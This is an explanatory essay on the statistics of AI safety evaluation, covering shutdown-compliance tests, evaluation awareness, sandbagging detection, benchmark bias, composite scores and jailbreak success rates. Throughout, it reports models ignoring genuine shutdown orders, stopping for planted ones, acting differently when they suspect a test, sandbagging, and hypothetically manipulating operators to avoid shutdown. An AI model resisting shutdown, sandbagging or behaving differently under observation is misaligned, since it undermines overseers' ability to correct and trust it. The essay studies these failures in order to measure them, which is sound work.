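Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, made obeying and disobeying equally easy. Twelve models played a game in which they named one of two actions, taking a reward now or waiting. In one version, a user ordered the model to take a small reward when waiting would yield more. In the other, the user ordered it to wait when taking the reward now would yield more. A model that tends to wait whatever the order would look disobedient in the first version and obedient in the second, so comparing the two versions separates obedience from a tendency to choose one action.

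Even here, one low score came from a misinterpreted order. Qwen3-30B-A3B followed the order to wait in only 7 of 20 trials, but in the other 13 it waited until the last round and then took the reward, treating the wait as over. Counting those 13 trials as obedient raises its score from 35% to 100%.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the order to wait in 1 of 20 trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 followed it in all 20. Neither model ever obeyed the order to take the smaller reward. The gap in waiting is too large to be explained by chance, although 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. However, the result comes from only one game, and giving up a reward is a milder test than accepting shutdown.

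### Genuine orders and planted ones

Corrigibility means accepting orders from those entitled to give them, so a good test should also check that a model ignores orders from anyone else. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. The recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers from the SWE-chat dataset. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

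The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check, and planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read. Stopping in response to a planted request is a mistake. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
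| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks much less corrigible than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the check, but with it Fable 5 never failed and DeepSeek failed 8.5% of the time. This is likely because Fable 5 tends not to follow orders it cannot verify, since it also ignored 31 of the 32 planted requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks excellent in the first two columns but stopped for most of the planted requests. A test with only genuine orders gives a high score to a model that obeys anyone, just as a refusal test with only harmful prompts gives a high score to a model that refuses everything.

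The signature may not account for the whole improvement. The version with the check also listed the available actions and reminded the model that it could verify the request, either of which could have made stopping more likely.

Doubt about authority does not explain every failure either, because 60.8% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed the signature. Some of those look like deliberate choices to finish the work. Others may be mistakes, because in 18.5% of the failures for which the researchers had a stated reason, the model agreed to stop and then selected "postpone". A language model sorted these stated reasons, and they may not be the real causes.

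The wording of the request affected models differently. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to obey 18.2% of plain orders to stop and accounted for almost all the failures on that wording. Kimi's highest failure rate, 7.4%, was on a message about an emergency in production.

Failure rates also depended on when the request came. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate was 21.6% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording and 2.9% in the last tenth, mostly because Qwen became less suspicious. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose instead, from 1.6% to 6.1%. A test that always interrupts early could therefore favour a different model from one that always interrupts late.

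### Too few scenarios to test invariance

Biyani and colleagues collected 63,000 responses in their main experiment, but they used only six wordings of the order and seven models, each from a different developer. Palisade and DeepMind used essentially one scenario, and Bühler and colleagues used two versions of one game.

A single scenario is not enough to test invariance, because a low rate could mean either that a model is less corrigible or that the scenario is unusually hard for it. With six wordings, an analyst can see that plain orders are unusually hard for Qwen compared with the other wordings, but not which wordings should serve as anchors. With only one model from each developer, an analyst cannot test even metric invariance between developers.

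Testing more tasks and positions makes the rates for these six wordings more precise, but does not show how a model would respond to a seventh wording. In the developer sessions, leaving out plain orders would lower Qwen's failure rate from 6.1% to about 3.7%, and leaving out the production emergency would lower Kimi's from 1.8% to about 0.7%. Four of the seven models had no failures in these sessions, so the test cannot rank those four against each other.

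The scenarios also cover only part of corrigibility. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

### When one model recognises the test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is when a model notices that it is being evaluated. If one model recognises a shutdown test more often than another, its results in the same scenario will more often reflect how it behaves under observation rather than how it ordinarily behaves.

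Suppose models A and B both stop in 80% of the scenarios they take for real work, but A recognises 60% of the scenarios as tests and B recognises 10%.

| Effect of recognition | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both models stop in 95% of recognised tests | 89% | 81.5% |
| Both models stop in 60% of recognised tests | 68% | 78% |

The models behave identically in ordinary use, yet either can appear more corrigible. The second row can occur because a model that suspects a test may treat the shutdown order as a puzzle to solve. In 33% of its non-compliant runs in DeepMind's original setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% in the smaller set of failures that followed an advance warning. Claude Opus 4.6 described the order to wait as a test or a manipulation in 11 of the 19 trials in which it disobeyed.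 These figures lack comparison rates for runs in which the models obeyed, so they do not establish that suspicion caused the disobedience.

Recognition rates differ a lot between models and between ways of measuring them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two successive Claude models.

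| Model | Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

A tester who counted spontaneous mentions would conclude that test recognition had fallen by four-fifths, while one who asked the model would conclude that it had more than tripled. Mentions are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Asking can overstate recognition, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

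Most published recognition rates are based on how often a model mentions being evaluated. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% in earlier models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition, and Qwen 3.5-27B peaked at 5.5%. But Donnelly and colleagues found that the same Qwen model mentioned being evaluated in 14.0% of its responses on HarmBench and 13.5% in a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. A recognition rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, so researchers cannot use a rate from one benchmark to correct a score on another.

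If testers could detect from a model's activations that it recognises an evaluation, they would not have to rely on the model mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues tested this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a symbol to its answer when it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then applied three kinds of interpretability method to its activations before the symbol appeared, and none could reliably predict it. Testers cannot yet match two models on silent recognition before comparing their behaviour.

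### Changing recognition and watching behaviour

Several experiments have directly altered models' recognition of tests, though they measured refusal and other safety behaviour instead of shutdown. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, located neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate of such mentions initially ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual levels reduced it to at most 1.4%. In the open model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

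Mentions of testing explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, so the fall is weaker evidence than it appears that the model refuses because it thinks it is being watched. Some of the neurons also promote refusal directly. When the researchers preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of testing remained rare. An experiment that suppresses recognition of testing can therefore overstate how much that recognition affects behaviour. The same caution applies to an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour.

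Editing a model's written reasoning has had smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which mentions of testing had limited influence on the benchmark behaviour of open models. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' recognition that they were being tested moved safety behaviour in different directions in different models. This result is the most awkward for comparisons, because no single correction would work for every model.

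Observational data can also mislead. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may have made it more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have been both easier to recognise as tests and easier to avoid.

A direct experiment on corrigibility would put the same order into settings that differ only in how much they resemble a test. ShutdownMod partly does this. Two language models estimated how likely each recording was to be an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks but 0.79 for the developer sessions, about the same as for genuine deployment records (0.81). Qwen's failure rate was 6.1% in the developer sessions and 0.9% and 11.7% on the benchmarks, so it had no simple relation with realism. The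 tasks and interfaces also differed between settings, and the judges' estimates may not match those the tested models would give.

### Can the answers reveal sandbagging?

A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, which usually means performing worse on purpose. On a safety test, it might instead act more cautiously than usual to look safe. Person-fit statistics measure how plausible a single model's pattern of answers is given its estimated trait, and an implausible pattern may be a sign of either behaviour.

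The usual statistic, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the chance of passing each item at the model's estimated θ. The analyst subtracts the value of l expected at that θ and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means that the model passed hard items and failed easy ones more often than it should.

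Suppose a refusal test has ten easy items, which a model with θ = 0 passes 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it passes 10% of the time. All twenty items have the same discrimination.

| Answers | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Estimated θ | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Cautious on some hard items, careless on some easy ones | 7 | 3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| More cautious on everything | 10 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

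The second pattern has the same total as the first but is very unlikely for any single θ. The third is what we would expect from a model with a higher θ. Because the analyst estimates θ from the altered answers, a uniform shift changes the estimate and leaves no misfit to detect, as happens with uniform bias in DIF analysis.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests this method on 196 HarmBench items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They used three versions of the instruction and set the threshold to flag 10% of genuine models.

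| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit | Range across the three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 runs (90%) | 80–100% |
| After a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 runs (97%) | 90–100% |
| Every item | 11 of 31 runs (35%) | 18–70% |

With only 31 runs, the true detection rate for uniform sandbagging could be from about 19% to 55%. Most of the detections came from the instruction that offered an incentive. Under the other two instructions, the method flagged 4 of 21 runs, not far above the false-positive rate.

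To catch uniform shifts, the researchers compared each model's θ on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two methods together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. The comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. It would miss a model that had also recognised the earlier test and behaved just as cautiously on it, and would wrongly flag a model whose developer had since made it safer.

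DIF like that on the accounts items in the honesty test can also produce an unusual pattern of answers, so a low l_z does not prove sandbagging. The models in the experiment were prompted to sandbag, and a model trained to evade detection might spread its changes more evenly. Applying the method to corrigibility would also require a large set of shutdown scenarios calibrated on many models, and existing studies have far fewer than the 196 items used in the experiment.

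## What follows for leaderboards?

A leaderboard ranks models by total score even when adjacent models are less than a percentage point apart. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much such small leads depend on which items a benchmark includes.

### Near ties and the choice of items

Zheng and Yang used existing results from five capability benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Each benchmark has between 1,267 and 14,042 items, with results from between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They sorted the models by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and recorded each model's owner, the account that had uploaded it.

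They then split the owners into two halves. On the first half, they fitted a statistical model with up to 128 dimensions to account for differences in capability, and estimated how much each item still favoured one family over another. They kept the 50% of items with the smallest differences, called low-DIF items, and used them to score the second half's models. Then they swapped the halves, so an owner's models never influenced the choice of items used to score them.

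Halving a test changes some ranks by chance, so as a control Zheng and Yang also scored the models on 1,000 random halves of each benchmark with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The next table covers near ties between models from different families and owners, meaning pairs at most one percentage point apart on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, full test and low-DIF items | Near ties | Reversed by low-DIF items | Reversed by random items | Excess (points) |
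|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall rankings changed little, with only 2.5–4.2% of model pairs from different families switching order. But in four of the five benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed 7–24% of all model pairs up to five points apart, while random items reversed 2–6%.

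A small lead can hide larger differences that mostly cancel out. Suppose model A scores 70% on a full benchmark and model B scores 69.5%. B might lead 71% to 69% on the low-DIF half, while A leads 71% to 68% on the other half. A's half-point lead then depends on how many items of each kind the benchmark's designers included.

WinoGrande is the exception, perhaps partly because it is short. A random half has only about 630 items, and chance alone reverses a third of the near ties.

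Differences between families explain only part of the excess. In the four affected benchmarks, near ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than they did with random items, and the excess was 7–18 points larger for pairs from different families. The size of the excess also depends on the method used to adjust for capability. With a second method, it fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. There is stronger evidence that the excess exists, since it remained in all four benchmarks when the researchers left out any one family or changed which models they included.

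No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. The same Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU and lost 0.5 on HellaSwag. The researchers also did not find out what makes an item favour a family. They had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, and no kind of content was reliably more common in either set.

Treating the low-DIF ranking as the correct one would be a mistake. Zheng and Yang say that their selection does not define a better construct or justify deleting the other items. One of their checks supports this caution. On MMLU, the low-DIF items reversed 40.7% of near ties, and a test made of the items they had replaced reversed 43.0%. A lead on the full test cannot reverse in both halves, because the full score is roughly their average. The two halves must therefore have put different models ahead in about 84% of near ties.

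The paper lists other limits. All the results come from one collection, MMLU and MMLU-Pro share content, and a name such as "Llama" can cover different architectures and training data. Some of what looks like DIF could be a difference in capability that the adjustment missed.

These are also capability tests with fixed answers, so the percentages do not apply to tests of honesty or refusal. Safety tests may well be less stable, because they are usually much shorter. If two models each pass about 90% of 400 independent items, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about 2 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better, even if every item is fair.

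### Composite safety scores

Many leaderboards average several benchmarks into one safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines composites that combine benchmarks pointing in opposite directions, such as tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of answering harmless ones. The researchers chose 25 items adaptively for each model and measured what they call recovery, which is how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking by the full composite.

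| Composite | Average correlation between its parts | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |

SORRY-Bench, like HarmBench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard means giving points for refusing harmless requests. With all eight benchmarks, the reversal also raised recovery using 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82. No item-selection method the researchers tried improved on random selection by as much.

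Good recovery makes a composite easier to estimate, but it doesn't necessarily make it a better guide to which model is safer. Suppose model L refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while model M refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones.

| Composite | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 77.5 | 87.5 |
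| The same, with the over-refusal test reversed | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Five refusal tests and one over-refusal test | 89.2 | 89.2 |

The reversed composite is a coherent measure of strictness, and it puts L ahead partly because L refuses harmless requests. Most buyers would prefer the first composite. The third has the same balance as the suite in the study, where five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and one tests over-refusal. M's advantage disappears under this third composite because the designers counted one behaviour five times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights in any average.

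The weights could be based on how often users make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones in a benchmark. In a collection of real conversations, those categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. If real requests resembled the benchmark's, the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones per million queries. Hateful requests would then produce about six times as many failures as self-harm requests, although their failure rate is only about twice as high.

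Some failures do much more damage than others, so their frequency is only part of what matters. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A leaderboard could publish the separate scores and let readers weight them.

### Answer styling in arenas

Arenas rank models by votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one they prefer. The ranking measures preference, which may depend on how an answer looks as well as what it says.

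Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated the chance that the first model wins as

P = σ(β₁ − β₂ + Σ γΔ).

The βs are the two models' ratings. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Leaving out the last term gives the ordinary ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the models' identities and other formatting.

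Ratings with and without this formatting adjustment correlated at 0.985, but Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Many of the 116 models have similar ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past many others. When the researchers also adjusted for answer length and language, the correlation was 0.931 and 36 models moved at least ten places.

Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on whether formatting is part of a good answer, just as the meaning of a DIF flag depends on whether the flagged skill is part of the construct. Clear headings can help a reader, but bold text can also make a weak answer look authoritative. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven capability benchmarks. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 for the ordinary ranking and 0.703 for the adjusted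 one. The adjusted ranking had slightly lower correlations on all seven, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. Readers can then see which positions depend on style, so this is more informative than picking the ranking that fits one's expectations. Measuring how much style itself sways voters would take an experiment that shows them the same content in plain and formatted versions.

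### When can attack success rates be compared?

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attempt succeeded. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), these rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

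The number of attempts often breaks the first condition. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392.

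The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request each time someone asks. With one attempt per request, the attack success rates are 20% for A and 5% for B. With 50 attempts, A's rate is still 20%, but B's is 92%. The single-attempt rate is relevant to casual users and the 50-attempt rate to persistent attackers, so a leaderboard should specify which rate it reports or include both.

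Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that such choices can reverse rankings of attack methods. One method led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts. Changing the scoring rule also changed the rankings. Across three open models, one method had the highest success rate of eight methods (96.0%) when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest (2.7%) when a language model checked whether the answer was useful. Many of the supposed successes merely restated the request.

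The models' ranking could also change. Under another attack method, Vicuna-7B looked more vulnerable than Qwen3-8B with the phrase rule (78% to 72%) but less vulnerable with the language model judge (32% to 50%). With only 50 requests, chance could explain the first gap and possibly the second.

The second condition, measurement validity, fails if the requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one benchmark. Under the company policy that the benchmark cited, answering was clearly a violation for one request, borderline for seven, and plainly allowed for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

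Validity also fails if the judge makes different errors on different models, even when it is equally accurate on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the reported success rates differ by 14 points. The middle rows of the table give the implied error rates.

| | System A | System B |
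|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each tested model and, where it matters, for each attack method.

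If people label a random sample of answers to check the judge, they can also use those labels to compare the models directly. With 200 labelled answers per model and true rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points. A sample of this size could confirm a gap of 20 points, but not one of 5.

### A reporting procedure

Current practice is far from this. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, usually without confidence intervals. Companies' system cards can have a more basic problem than untested invariance. xAI scored lies under different rules in its cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so the published rates are not directly comparable, even between these two models.

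A leaderboard that wants its ranks to support claims about honesty, corrigibility or refusal could work through six steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Release the results for every item.
3. Test every model in more than one format and score the answers with more than one judge.
4. Test how many traits the items measure, then look for DIF.
5. Report interactions and tied ranks.
6. Keep anchors when the test changes.

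The claim comes first because it determines what the later steps must show. "Model A is safer" is too vague to test, whereas "On the first attempt, in English and without a system prompt, A complies with fewer harmful requests of these kinds than B" specifies the behaviour, the conditions and the population of requests. Supporting this claim requires only accurate counts and a fair sample of requests, while a claim about A's disposition also requires evidence of invariance.

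Item-level data let other people check the result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that testers publish each item's content, the test conditions, and each model response with its score. The paper also presents OpenEval, a repository with 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared format and a community repository for evaluation results.

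Such data can reveal problems that total scores don't show. In a deduction test about which animals fear which, the OpenEval researchers found that the items fell into three clusters, which largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Some differences between models therefore seem to reflect a preference for naming certain animals.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys using only a response matrix. They flagged items on which more capable models were more likely to disagree with the key. According to a panel of strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, excluding questions with no clear answer. On a safety test, the same pattern could instead mean that capable models share a real weakness, so flagged items would need a closer look.

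Publishing test items makes them more likely to end up in training data. The OpenEval researchers reply that openness also helps developers filter the items out and helps outsiders investigate leaks. They add that testers can hold some items back, restrict access or delay release. Some responses to safety tests also contain dangerous information, so a tester could publish the scores and item categories and show the full text only to vetted auditors.

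In the third step, every model takes the same items in every format, and every judge scores the same answers. If formats or judges differ between models, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from those conditions. The tester should also repeat the runs and have people check some of the judges' verdicts for each model.

Leaderboards should test dimensionality before DIF because a matching score that mixes several traits can produce false flags, which may explain most of the flags in the HarmBench audit. Few leaderboards have enough models for either test. Pooled data will help, but even OpenEval has at most 252 models for any one dataset, divided among many developers. A leaderboard that cannot run these tests should report that invariance between developers is untested, because "no DIF found" would imply that it had been tested.

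The results should show each model's score in every format and under every judge, along with how much each model's lead over another changes across these conditions. An average across conditions is useful only if its weights match some intended use.

When some models' scores are too close to separate, a leaderboard can report a range of possible ranks for each model instead of giving neighbours the same rank. Suppose three models score 92%, 89% and 86%, and a lead must exceed 4 points to be statistically clear. The first model is clearly ahead of the third, but neither is clearly separated from the second, so their ranges are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 in order of score. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus those clearly behind it. Leads that reverse under another reasonable format or judge should not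 count as clear. With many models, the threshold must also allow for the number of comparisons.

### Linking one version of a test to the next

Leaderboards replace items as models improve or as questions leak, so a score of 85% no longer means what it did. Scores on the old and new versions are comparable only if the versions have something in common. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the usual anchors are items that appear in both versions or test-takers who answer both.

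Suppose all items discriminate equally and an analyst calibrates each version separately. The anchors, which are the items common to both versions, have an average difficulty of −1.4 on the old scale and −1.0 on the new one. The analyst subtracts 0.4 from every difficulty and every θ in the new calibration to put them on the old scale. Zheng and Yang cite work by Habba and colleagues that avoids this adjustment by holding the anchors' parameters fixed as a set of benchmarks grows.

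Both approaches assume that the anchor items have stayed equally hard. If newer models have been trained on them, the anchors become easier for those models, and the analysis overestimates θ for every new model. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk. A dozen anchors on one topic would still be a poor choice, because a single change in training could affect all of them.

Models can serve as anchors too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* split large benchmarks into as many as 50 parts and linked them through the thousands of models that had answered every item. A safety leaderboard could keep a few old models and run them on each new version of its test. Their weights are fixed, so they cannot have learned the new items, and a change in their scores shows how the test has changed. If the common items and the old models imply different adjustments, one set of anchors is probably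 faulty.

The old models must be unchanged, which is hard to guarantee for a model available only through a company's servers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same TruthfulQA questions to one hosted model twice, two months apart. The scored results differed on 33.6% of the items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from ordinary variation. Open models that the tester stores locally are safer anchors, though a small set of them may not show how the new items work for commercial models.

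### What the procedure costs

Running eight models once on 400 requests, with one judge, produces 3,200 answers and 3,200 verdicts. Using two formats, three runs and two judges raises this to 19,200 answers and 38,400 verdicts. If people also label 200 answers per model, that adds 1,600 human judgements, which may cost more than all the computing.

A smaller design runs the full test once and repeats only a random 100 requests in both formats, with three runs and both judges. It needs about 7,200 answers and 12,000 verdicts. It would reveal large interactions but miss many of the small ones that determine the order of nearly tied models. This is a reasonable trade-off for most leaderboards, because they can report close models as tied.

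Adaptive testing can shorten tests further. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, about ten well-chosen items per model were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard much as the full benchmarks did. But such short tests depend on the items working the same way for new models. One biased item distorts a score more in a test of ten items than in a test of 400, so short tests suit frequent checks during development better than comparisons between companies.

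Publishing results for each item takes relatively little work, since the tester has already generated them. Most of the work is converting and checking files, and shared formats reduce it. Even a small leaderboard can therefore include these results, along with a precise claim and rank ranges. The steps that take more work matter most when a close comparison decides a release or a large purchase.

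Some comparisons don't need most of the procedure. Counts of how often models refused a fixed list of prompts are valid as counts if the judge is accurate. When the gap between two models is large, their order can be correct despite considerable error. Suppose a judge reports that A refuses 95% of requests and B refuses 60%. If the judge is wrong about at most 10% of each model's answers, A's true rate is at least 85% and B's is at most 70%, so A still refuses more. With scores of 95% and 80%, the same error could reverse the order. A format interaction smaller than the gap also cannot reverse the order.

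Comparisons within a model family are somewhat safer, because related models often share a tokeniser and a style of answering. In Zheng and Yang's study, ranking models on the low-DIF items of MMLU reversed 24.1% of near ties within families and 40.7% between families. The within-family rate was still 10 points above chance. A developer that has trained its new model on material resembling the test also cannot rely on comparisons with its earlier models being safer.

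Finding a single serious failure in a model doesn't require comparing it with other models. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, red teaming can show that a vulnerability exists without measuring how common it is. If a tester gets a model to ignore a genuine shutdown order, the developer has a problem to fix regardless of the model's rank.
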